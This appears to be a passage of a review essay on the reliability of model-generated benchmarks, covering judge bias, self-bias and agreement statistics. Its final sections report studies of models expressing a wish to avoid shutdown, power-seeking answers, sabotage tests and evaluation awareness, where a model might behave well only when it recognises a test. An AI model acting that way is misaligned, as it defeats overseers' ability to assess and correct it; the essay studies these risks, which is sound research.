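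Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also found that rubrics help. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having models write their own rubric before judging reduced contradictory verdicts on the same pair by 16.1%, and contradictions across a whole set of answers by 11.0%. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as they often would be if a validator always chose the response with bullet points.

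Training can also reduce these biases. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on examples in which the worse response had been made longer, more confident or otherwise more appealing, and the judges became less biased. To measure this, they built a benchmark covering 12 biases and removed pairs in which the change had reversed a strong model's preference. This check removes pairs in which the change actually improved the worse response, but it may also remove pairs in which the strong model preferred that response because of its own bias. The benchmark could therefore understate any bias that model has.

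Using a different model as the validator is a simpler precaution. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a generator of research questions that involve calculation, used the same model to write the questions and filter them for difficulty. When the team repeated the filtering with a Llama model, 78.8% of the questions that the first filter had kept passed again. The other fifth would have been left out if the Llama model had done the filtering.

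### Agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other

Builders often defend a model's labels by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In PreAct-Bench, for example, GPT-5 mini wrote pairs of scenarios, one harmless and one with a hidden unethical goal, so the labels came from the generator. People read 200 of the scenarios, without any openly unethical steps, and judged where each was heading. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 between people and 0.62 when the comparison included GPT-5 mini's labels. *PreAct-Bench* takes this as confirmation that the labels are valid.

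The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. If two people are each right 84% of the time, with independent mistakes and two equally common labels, each person's chance-corrected agreement with a perfect answer key would be 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68. Their agreement with each other would be 0.68², or about 0.46, because both people's mistakes lower it. A person's agreement with the key is therefore higher than agreement between two people as soon as the key is more accurate than one person. A benchmark's answer key should be that accurate, which is why builders collect several labels and take a majority or adjudicate.

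PreAct-Bench also excluded annotators whose F1 score was below 0.3. If that score used GPT-5 mini's labels as the correct answers, which seems likely, excluding the people who disagreed most with them would itself have raised the agreement. Even an agreement figure without this bias would show only that people can tell which scenarios GPT-5 mini presented as unethical.

Dentan and colleagues make a similar argument for their factuality labels, reporting that the models differed from people about as much as people differed from each other. They measured this after removing every answer on which the two models disagreed, so the finding applies only to the easier material.

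In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object more generally that agreement with people is only one kind of evidence for validity. Relying on it assumes that the human judgments measure the right thing, but researchers often give annotators vague or inconsistent instructions. A model and people could then agree because they misread the task in the same way.

### The alternative annotator test

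Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace this loose comparison with a statistical test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model. The test then goes through these steps:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the remaining people's labels. A tie counts in favour of both.
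3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of human work and is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

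For example, a model might do better than the left-out person on 12 of 100 items, do worse on 18 and tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 82% and the person's is 88%. The 6-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20 points allowed for an expert, so the model wins. Against a crowdworker it would lose, because the gap is not significantly smaller than the 10 points allowed. A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

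On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. Results also varied within datasets. Every model tested on images of skin lesions passed when rating colour but struggled with shape. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor test for data in which different people label different items, and the results with newer models were similar. Of 201 pairings of a model and a dataset, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each model. Many of the failures came from small open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

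A model can pass the test without producing good labels. In the original study, GPT-4o passed on a task with 16 categories for the relation between two words, although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. People also did poorly on that task. Omar and colleagues warn that when people barely agree, a pass is weak evidence that the labels contain any useful signal, and they recommend running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups of annotators usually passed, so its labels could ignore a minority view altogether.

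A pass is even weaker evidence about the items. If a category makes up 2% of a benchmark, a sample of 100 items will contain about two examples, and a model could get both wrong with almost no effect on the result. If the permitted labels are too broad, the people and the model will agree on the same broad labels. The test would also give the same result if the items were near-copies of one another, as long as the model labelled them as people did.

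Finally, if the builder runs the test after filtering, the annotators don't see the items the filter removed. To find out what was removed, the builder also has to have people label a sample of the rejected items, without telling the annotators that a model had rejected them.

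## Effects on difficulty, scores and model rankings

A model-generated benchmark can be easier than a human-written one, or rank models differently, even when its labels are correct. Researchers can test for these differences by having a model recreate a human-written benchmark under the same guidelines, then evaluating the same models on both versions. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) did this with two reading comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP, in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*

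### Rebuilding CondaQA and DROP

Both tests ask questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA covers the implications of negation, and DROP covers quantities, such as the difference between two numbers in a passage. Both include edited versions of their items. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions, except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too. A model that says both times that the man could still use his guitar has probably not understood what the exception covers. An item and its edited versions form a group, and consistency is the share of groups in which a model answers every version correctly.

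Gill and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4 Turbo, an April 2024 model that is far weaker than current ones. They first gave it prompts based on the crowdworkers' instructions, but few of its questions were valid. They then wrote prompts that split the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to identify what the passage negated, imagine the opposite, consider what followed from the negation, and then write a question. In trials of 16 questions, 37.5% of the CondaQA questions written this way were valid. For DROP, 25% of the questions from an early prompt were valid.

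Most of the improvement came from filtering. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the pipeline kept the first one that passed a series of checks, each a separate call to a model. The CondaQA checks removed questions that restated the negation or asked about something else in the passage. For DROP, the researchers gave the model examples of nine kinds of reasoning and had it write a question of each kind, then rank the questions. They also removed questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport. Giving the model a similar list of reasoning types for CondaQA made the questions much worse.

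One of the researchers judged 72.8% of a sample of 114 final CondaQA questions valid, and 88.7% of a sample of 100 final DROP questions. The final DROP prompt had scored 16 out of 16 in its trial. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% would get a perfect score about 15% of the time, and a misleading score becomes more likely when a builder tries many prompts and keeps the best. The model was good at some edits, such as rephrasing or removing a negation, but poor at adding a reasoning step to a DROP question.

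### Which items researchers preferred

Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared generated items with the originals and chose the ones that better met the guidelines. Generated CondaQA questions won 35.5% of the comparisons and lost 32.3%, and generated DROP questions won 25.0% and lost 18.8%. The rest were ties. There were only 63 pairs of questions, with 11 wins and 10 losses for CondaQA and 8 wins and 6 losses for DROP, so neither difference is strong evidence of a preference. For the DROP edits that add a reasoning step, the reviewers preferred the human versions, by 34.4% to 18.8%.

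Experts preferred generated items more clearly among those that both the annotator and one of the study's authors had accepted as valid. In this subset, they preferred the generated question to the original by 53.3% to 20.0% for CondaQA and by 31.8% to 4.5% for DROP. However, this selection favours the generator because it removes bad generated items but not bad human ones. It is safer to conclude only that experts who compared the questions side by side did not find the generated ones worse. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals.

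### How the scores changed

For the final comparison, Gill and colleagues used only generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer. The team tested five models on both versions. DROP is scored by token F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference.

| Tested model | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, generated | DROP F1, human | DROP F1, generated |
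|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every score in the table is higher on the generated version, though Llama's CondaQA accuracy barely changed. Consistency sometimes fell. The share of CondaQA questions that Llama answered correctly for all four versions of the passage dropped from 51.2% to 36.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen scored one to three points lower on some consistency measures.

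The order of the models stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA. GPT-4o went from last to first in accuracy, and Llama went from first to third. In consistency across all four passages, Llama went from first to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones, even for comparing models. The evidence for this is weak, because only 59 generated CondaQA questions remained after filtering for the accuracy comparison. The best and worst models were 7.8 points apart on them, or about five questions.

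The increase on DROP is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set, which is less than two points below its 84.8 on the generated questions. Similarly, o3-mini scored 84.3 on a larger set of original questions, and using that score as the baseline would reduce its gain from 16.6 points to 6.6. Gill and colleagues checked whether an excess of numerical answers explained why the sample was hard, but the generated questions had even more of them. The sample consisted of questions to which people had chosen to add a reasoning step, and these may have been harder to begin with.

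CondaQA does not have this problem, because o3-mini scored 72.4% on the human version both in the sample and on the full development set. The gains on the generated version, 10.7 points for o3-mini and 14.3 for GPT-4o, are therefore better evidence that generated questions can be easier, although the smaller CondaQA gains could be due to chance.

### Why the generated questions may have been easier

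Gill and colleagues argue that the generated items followed the guidelines more strictly because they were simpler. The crowdworkers interpreted the instructions slightly differently and sometimes added a twist, which could look like a flaw beside a plainer item but made the question harder. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27.2 words and generated ones 18.4. Length is only a rough sign of complexity, and Gill and colleagues did not measure how varied the questions were, so their study can't show how much of the difference came from homogenisation.

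Another possible cause is that DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an older reading system, BiDAF, could not answer. Gill and colleagues left this requirement out because it can lead to unnatural questions, so only the human-written version was screened for difficulty. They also suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions more valid but also easier. If so, a builder who asked directly for difficult questions might get a harder benchmark from the same model.

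### Systems that search for hard questions

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for topics on which models do badly. GPT-4 proposes five topics in a subject such as economics and writes a small test on each one. A second model takes the tests, and GPT-4 receives the scores before proposing the next five. After eight rounds, the system picks the topic with the best combination of difficulty, spread between models and unexpected rankings.

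GPT-4 can write questions that it couldn't answer unaided because it is given information or tools that the tested models lack. For history it has the relevant Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes a program that calculates the answer. Li and colleagues measured difficulty by the best model's error rate. This was higher on the generated questions than on human benchmarks in history (44% compared with 10%), economics (32% compared with 6%), science (48% compared with 40%) and mathematics (51% compared with 39%), but lower on multilingual questions (11% compared with 61%). The reported average increase of 22% matches the results for history, economics and science, but the average across all five subjects is only about 6 points.

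Some of the difficulty comes from poor questions. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the labels overall and 7.2% of those in science. One science question asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea creatures, during the Permian-Triassic extinction. The recorded answer is about a wave of extinctions 10 million years earlier. A model that knows the subject well but hasn't seen the article would be unlikely to give that answer.

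AutoBencher's rankings also have to be interpreted differently, because its search rewards results that differ from earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on human economics tests but came 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. These may be real differences in knowledge, but a search through 40 topics for surprising rankings will also find some that are due to chance. New questions about Fordism would show whether the result holds. Even if it does, a ranking on one topic is weak evidence of which model knows more economics.

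BenchMaker aims to match human benchmarks instead. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) mainly used GPT-4o mini, another 2024 model, as its generator. The model's difficulty ratings for its own language-understanding questions had a correlation of only 0.089 with the tested models' error rates. The correlation was 0.415 for a count of how often the model's answers differed from the recorded one when it answered each question several times. BenchMaker uses this count to pick the hardest questions so far and gives them to the generator as examples to surpass.

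The table shows the average error rate of 21 models on the hardest part of each benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Human questions | Simple prompting | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 65.2% | 57.0% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.4% | 53.2% | 64.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 48.1% | 53.6% | 63.4% |

Simple prompting produced easier questions in two of the three subjects, which fits Gill and colleagues' finding. BenchMaker closed the gap in both subjects, but its difficulty measure can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong label.

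In Yuan and colleagues' tests on mathematics, before they added the search for difficulty, correcting labels reduced the error rate on the hardest questions from 54.8% to 43.4%, so errors in the answer key had made the models look worse than they were. The search then raised the rate to 65.0%, while the label-correctness score, on a scale where the human benchmark is 1, fell from 0.987 to 0.922. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from new labelling errors. In a manual check of 80 BenchMaker questions, three had wrong labels and three were confusing, a fault rate of 7.5%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be between about 3% and 15%.

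### Results with newer generators

BenchBench tested newer generators, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not rebuild CondaQA or DROP. Zheng and colleagues measured how well each generator's items discriminate between models. An item discriminates well if the models that get it right also tend to do well on the rest of the test. Average discrimination was highest (0.30) for GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected items, and lowest (0.19) for the Qwen generator, which had the most.

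Across the six generators, the correlation between the share of rejected items and discrimination was −0.62. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets look hard because their questions are ambiguous or wrong, though with only six generators, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. They also report that questions Qwen had designed to be tricky reduced strong models' accuracy by 62.1 percentage points on a Chinese test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. They count this as effective design, but a high share of Qwen's items were bad, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects real difficulty.

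BenchBench also compared the ranking of the tested models on each generated set with a reference ranking, and the agreement varied sharply between subjects. Models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with their skill at writing them (rank correlation 0.37), so a benchmark builder can't assume that the newest and strongest model will write the best test.

Other evidence is more favourable. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, cites Gill and colleagues as a warning but also cites Majurski and Matuszek, who found that tests generated from real documents can reproduce the model rankings from human-written benchmarks. The documents may help because they supply facts and variety that the generator would not produce on its own.

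In *CHIMERA* (2026), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for language models. The judges didn't know where the problems came from. This comparison resembles the preference study for CondaQA and DROP, with models in place of researchers, and has the same limitation, since judges can prefer a problem for its clarity even if it is easier to solve. CHIMERA's problems were also meant for training models rather than testing them.

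The same issue affects tests of models that grade answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) argues that existing tests of this kind mostly use solutions written by models, whose style and mistakes are familiar to the graders. It found a substantial gap between grading of synthetic solutions and grading of real students' work. A grader's score on a generated benchmark may therefore poorly predict how well it would grade in a school.

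### When models rank themselves

A benchmark may favour a model that wrote or scored it, an advantage called self-bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish.

Each model wrote 200 texts in each language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the scores into ranks for each text, because one model might simply be a more generous marker than another. They then calculated:

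self-bias = the model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. The average ranks for the four languages in the table are all below 2, probably because translations with equal scores shared the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
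|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own benchmark and 1.67 on the other two, so its self-bias was −0.55. Gemini's was −0.26 and GPT's was −0.29. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark, so someone choosing a translator would pick a different model depending on which one had made the benchmark.

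The measure is weak because it uses the other two models, rather than a correct ranking, as its reference. Each of them also favours itself, which can push the third model down and make its self-ranking look more inflated than it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures relative preference, not distance from a correct ranking. Still, the three models can't all be the best translator, so at least two of the benchmarks must have the wrong winner.

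### Writing the test and scoring it

Xu and colleagues tested the two possible sources of bias separately. In one condition, each model wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, an independent system for rating translations, scored the results. In the other, the texts came from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and each model only did the scoring.

| Average self-bias | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
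| Model writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Model scores the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Model does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since all three models had a stronger bias when they did both the writing and the scoring than when they only wrote the texts. But for Gemini and GPT, scoring alone produced a stronger bias than doing both. Although the texts differed between these conditions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, they suggest that a benchmark builder should replace the scorer first. That would leave a smaller bias from the texts.

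Part of the bias from writing arose because the models had to write a reference translation for each text, which seems to have led them to write texts that were easy to translate. On MetricX-QE's scale, where lower is better, Gemini's Bemba texts scored 2.73 when it also wrote the references and 8.49 when it wrote only the texts. However, all three models still showed self-bias on Bemba when asked only for texts.

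### How similar texts contribute to self-bias

Xu and colleagues suspected that each model was writing texts with its own repetitive habits, which it could translate better than its rivals could. To test this, they developed chrF@K, which is based on chrF, a measure of how much the strings of characters in two texts overlap. They compared each text with all the others from the same model and averaged the five highest scores. Then they did the same with texts from each of the other models.

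Using only the closest matches makes the measure sensitive to near-repetition. In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 against one another and about 32 against those of the other two models. The difference was smaller for Claude, whose texts scored 38.6 against one another and about 36 against the others. Each model's texts resembled one another more than the other models' texts, even though they covered different topics and the prompts had asked for a range of styles and lengths.

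In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's contained long runs of repeated words, while Claude's had none. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a fluent sentence without the repetition. Gemini removed such repetition from its own texts slightly more often than the other translators did. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 0, which may have made the repetition worse.

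More varied texts reduced the bias. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most similar and the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts and scored the translations with MetricX-QE. Self-bias was −0.24 on the most similar texts and −0.17 on the least similar for Gemini, −0.30 and −0.20 for GPT, and −0.21 and +0.05 for Claude. The practical gain is smaller, because a benchmark builder would usually start from an ordinary mix of texts rather than the most similar ones. For Gemini, a random selection had a bias of −0.21.

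Choosing the least similar source texts reduced bias less when the models also did the scoring. Claude's bias went only from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT's barely changed. A model that gives its own translations higher scores will continue to do so even when the source texts are varied.

Xu and colleagues found much less bias when the models wrote in languages they know well. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, no model's self-bias was stronger than −0.15. In a separate experiment with open-ended chatbot questions, Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba. GPT's was about −0.2 in both, so using a common language does not guarantee a neutral test. For translation from Chinese to English, nearly all the scores were so close to the maximum of 6 that they could show little favouritism. The strongest results therefore apply to languages with little training data, where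 builders also have the most reason to use a generator.

### Wrong answers that the generator repeats

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied self-bias in tests with definite answers, mostly using human benchmarks instead of other models as the standard. It divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, to correct for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. A model's self-bias is this ratio on its own benchmark minus the ratio on a human one. For example, a model that scores 66% on a human test where the reference models average 60% has a ratio of 1.1. If its ratio on its own test is 1.2, its self-bias is 0.1.

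Across seven generators, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

- For style, each model reworded human questions, which kept their human labels. The bias was 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding.
- For subject matter, OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and relabelled each model's questions. The bias was 0.025 and 0.008.
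- For wrong labels, each model supplied the labels for human questions. The bias was 0.092 and 0.055.

In both subjects, most of the self-bias came from wrong labels. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The test of subject matter also used o3-mini in place of human annotators. But the effects differ enough in size that their order of importance is probably right for these models.

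A generator benefits from its own wrong labels because it tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. Suppose 100 labels in a benchmark of 1,000 questions are wrong. Model A gets 80% of the other 900 right and model B gets 78%, which gives them 720 and 702 points. If each also matches 10 of the wrong labels, A leads by 73.0% to 71.2%. But if B wrote the labels and repeats 60 of its mistakes, B leads by 76.2% to 73.0%.

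This example also shows the limit of an argument in the BenchMaker paper, where Yuan and colleagues derive a test for whether one model is really better than another when some labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels does not appear in their formula. Leaving it out is valid if both models are equally likely to match a wrong label, because the errors then shrink the gap between the models without reversing it. That assumption fails when one model is the generator, and it may also fail for a closely related model that makes similar mistakes.

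### Mixing several generators

Silencer, the 2025 study's proposed system, addresses the three causes separately. The generators pool their lists of topics and reword one another's questions. Each generator then compares its label with the other models' answers and reasoning, and decides whether to change the label. Finally, the system combines the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined result, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

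The table gives the mathematics results, with BenchMaker used to write the questions. The correlation is between the models' scores on the generated benchmark and their scores on the human one.

| Version of the benchmark | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With shared topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Several generators, equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
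| Several generators, adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Averaged over all tasks and methods, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in mathematics came from mixing the benchmarks. If five generators contribute equally, each writes a fifth of the questions, so mixing alone would reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to 0.020. The near-zero result therefore doesn't mean that the individual questions became neutral.

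Mixing also can't remove a bias that the generators share. If they all leave out the same kind of question or make the same mistake, their benchmarks will agree, and the weighting will count that agreement as a sign of quality. After the label checks, o3-mini still marked about 11% of the mathematics labels as wrong, down from 12%. A model from outside the group would lose points for answering those questions correctly.

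### Which comparisons remain reliable

A generated benchmark can still separate models that are far apart in ability. Xu and colleagues had their three large models write and score Bemba translation tests for three weaker open models. All three large models ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. GPT ranked Qwen3 somewhat lower than the others did, but the gaps were wide enough that the order stayed the same.

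The scores of 21 models on BenchMaker's language-understanding questions had a correlation of 0.969 with their scores on MMLU-Pro. But those models ranged from Vicuna 7B, an early and very weak chatbot, to DeepSeek-V3, and a wide range makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the generated benchmark adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points to each. The correlation with the true scores is then 20 / √(20² + 5²), or 0.97. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation would be 3 / √(3² + 5²), or 0.51.

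With that amount of error, two models whose true scores are 3 points apart would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time, while two models 20 points apart almost never would. Writing more questions would reduce only the part of this error that comes from sampling.

The correlation with MMLU-Pro was lower when the Silencer study used BenchMaker under different conditions, with seven generators, a stronger set of tested models and fewer questions on each topic. It averaged 0.682, compared with 0.969 in BenchMaker's own evaluation. Having fewer questions probably explains part of the drop, since BenchMaker's correlation was 0.898 with 125 questions and 0.969 with 500.

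A generated benchmark therefore cannot reliably rank leading models whose scores are close, especially if one of those models wrote the questions or scored the answers. A builder who needs such a ranking can at least exclude the generator and related models from the comparison, or repeat the test with another generator and see whether the order changes.

Absolute scores are even less reliable. A score of 90% on a generated version of DROP does not mean that a model would get 90% on the original, and a low score may come from bad labels as easily as from hard questions. To interpret a score, a builder needs to test the same models on some human-written items for the same task.

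Human-written benchmarks are also an imperfect standard. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively badly on nearly all the generated tests, and attributed this to the models probably having seen the human-written benchmarks during training. In such cases, the generated test may be fairer, because the models' scores on the human-written benchmark are too high. Testing the models on human-written questions that none of them has seen would show which score to trust.

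## Generated tests of alignment and the problem of realism

Gill and colleagues could compare generated questions with the human-written originals, but tests of how a model tends to behave, rather than what it knows, often have no human-written counterpart. These tendencies include sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and power-seeking, which is gaining more control or resources than a task requires.

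Developers want to find a model's bad tendencies before they release it, so they have no real use to draw examples from, and the worst cases would be rare even after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, wanted to know whether a model would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that many such risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Testers therefore have to invent the situations, and a language model can generate hundreds of them.

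Generated alignment tests often have no answer key either. In the AISI study, a language model graded each transcript for sabotage and flagged a few. People read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm. The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, so it had no real cases for checking whether the grader would miss sabotage.

### Anthropic's model-written evaluations

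Anthropic released one of the first large collections of generated tests of model tendencies in December 2022. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) describes 154 datasets on personality, politics, ethics, social bias and risks from advanced AI.

For 133 of them, the researchers instructed a model to list statements that a person with a certain trait would agree with and other people would not. They swapped "agree" and "disagree" in the instruction to get statements for the opposite label. The model wrote 5,000 samples for each label, and a second model estimated how likely each label was to be right. The researchers kept the statements with the highest estimates, at most 500 per label. They then asked the tested model whether each statement was something it would say.

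Across the project, crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. In the 133 datasets of statements, a majority of three workers approved 95.5% of the labels, and the average rating for relevance was 4.4 out of 5. The tests also showed for the first time that larger models more often repeated back the opinion of a user who had introduced himself and stated his views, and that models with more preference training more often expressed a wish to avoid being shut down.

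As with PreAct-Bench, the high agreement shows only that people could tell which answer went with which trait, not that a model whose answers express a desire for power would act to get it. Perez and colleagues note that a model may write "I desire wealth" only because that is a likely continuation of the text.

The crowdworkers also noticed that quality was lower on complex topics, that variety was limited and differed between labels, and that most examples tested a strong version of the behaviour. The filter probably contributed to the last problem, because the statements a model labels most confidently tend to be the most blatant. One published example tests whether the model would say that hurting some people is necessary for larger social goals. A model would pass this test if it never endorsed the idea openly but still tilted its advice in that direction.

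### What a later audit found

In 2024, researchers audited 24,500 of Anthropic's multiple-choice questions about advanced AI risks. People had written about a third of the questions and language models had written the rest. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, so a tested model should have shown roughly the same tendencies on each. On average, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku's answers matched the tested behaviour differed by 23 percentage points between the two sets, and GPT-3.5's rate differed by 14 points. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

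The largest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. But the audit found that some answer keys, including the one for power-seeking, were completely inverted. If that error was still in the model-written set during the comparison, Haiku's true rate on that set was 12%, which is 13 points below its rate on the human-written questions rather than 63 points above.

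The two sets of power-seeking questions also formed separate clusters when the researchers mapped their embeddings, and a simple classifier distinguished them with 99% accuracy. The researchers had trouble telling them apart when they read random samples. Some of the separation may come from formatting, since the human-written questions had consistent headings while the model-written ones used several, such as "CHOICES" and "Pick one:".

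Other faults were easier to see. A few answer options contained hints such as "(PICK THIS)", some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. Even so, GPT-4o mini rated the model-written questions higher for quality on average (8.1 out of 10) than the human-written ones (7.2), and the researchers warned against treating the human set as a gold standard.

They addressed these problems by using a stronger generator, requesting 40 questions in one call to reduce duplicates, varying the framing, and dropping questions with a quality score below 7. They also proposed limit testing, in which a model has to give the most power-seeking answer it can, then the least power-seeking one. If its answer doesn't change, the question may be confusing or mislabelled, although a refusal can produce the same result.

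With new questions, the gap in responses fell to 2–3 points and the classifier's accuracy to 70%. Both improvements relied on prompts that steered the generator towards topics from the human-written questions. The researchers left those prompts out of the final version to allow a wider range of topics, so these figures don't apply to the released questions. Their two embedding-based measures of diversity hardly changed on average.

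### How a model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a reading question as machine-written still has to work out the answer. But when a test measures how a model tends to behave, the model could behave well because it recognises the test, and then behave differently in real use. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness.

Homogenisation makes generated tests easier to recognise, because many weak signs can together provide strong evidence. Suppose ten features of wording or plot are each twice as common in generated scenarios as in real conversations. If the features are independent, all ten are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to occur together in a generated scenario as in a real conversation, even though a person might not find any one of them suspicious.

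Models seem to represent the difference between test prompts and real ones internally. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. These are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes separated test prompts from real ones, and they also classified existing safety evaluations as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar distinction in six other open models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

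The choice of transcripts also affects such results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has models classify 413 transcripts from evaluations (315 chats and 98 agent sessions) and 333 from real use (188 chats and 145 agent sessions). Someone who labelled every chat an evaluation and every agent session real use would be right on 460 of the 746 transcripts, or 62%, without reading any of them. The benchmark keeps the two formats as separate datasets, so results can be compared more fairly within each format.

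### Separating style from task

AISI built its sabotage tests on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model plays the user and writes the output of any software tools, while the model under test attempts the task. Souly and colleagues found that the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results, so they copied the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as closely as they could.

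A model might still recognise the test from its environment, meaning the simulated user and tool output, or from the task itself. To separate the two, the researchers took records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in the simulated environment. Since the tasks matched, any difference a model could detect should have come from the environment.

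Each model was shown one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 62% may overstate how recognisable the environment was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real transcripts, while each model judged its own simulated ones, so Opus may have distinguished between two models' writing. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet judged the original Petri's transcripts more test-like than AISI's in 74% of comparisons.

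However, the models could still distinguish AISI's sabotage scenarios from the real coding sessions, and often gave the high stakes as their reason. More natural dialogue can't stop models from recognising tests this way. Suppose that 10,000 of a model's next million conversations are tests that offer a chance of sabotage, and that only 1 in 10,000 of the other 990,000 offers one. There would then be 99 real opportunities and 10,000 simulated ones. A model that used these rates would assign a probability of about 99% to any such opportunity being a test, even if the simulation were perfect.

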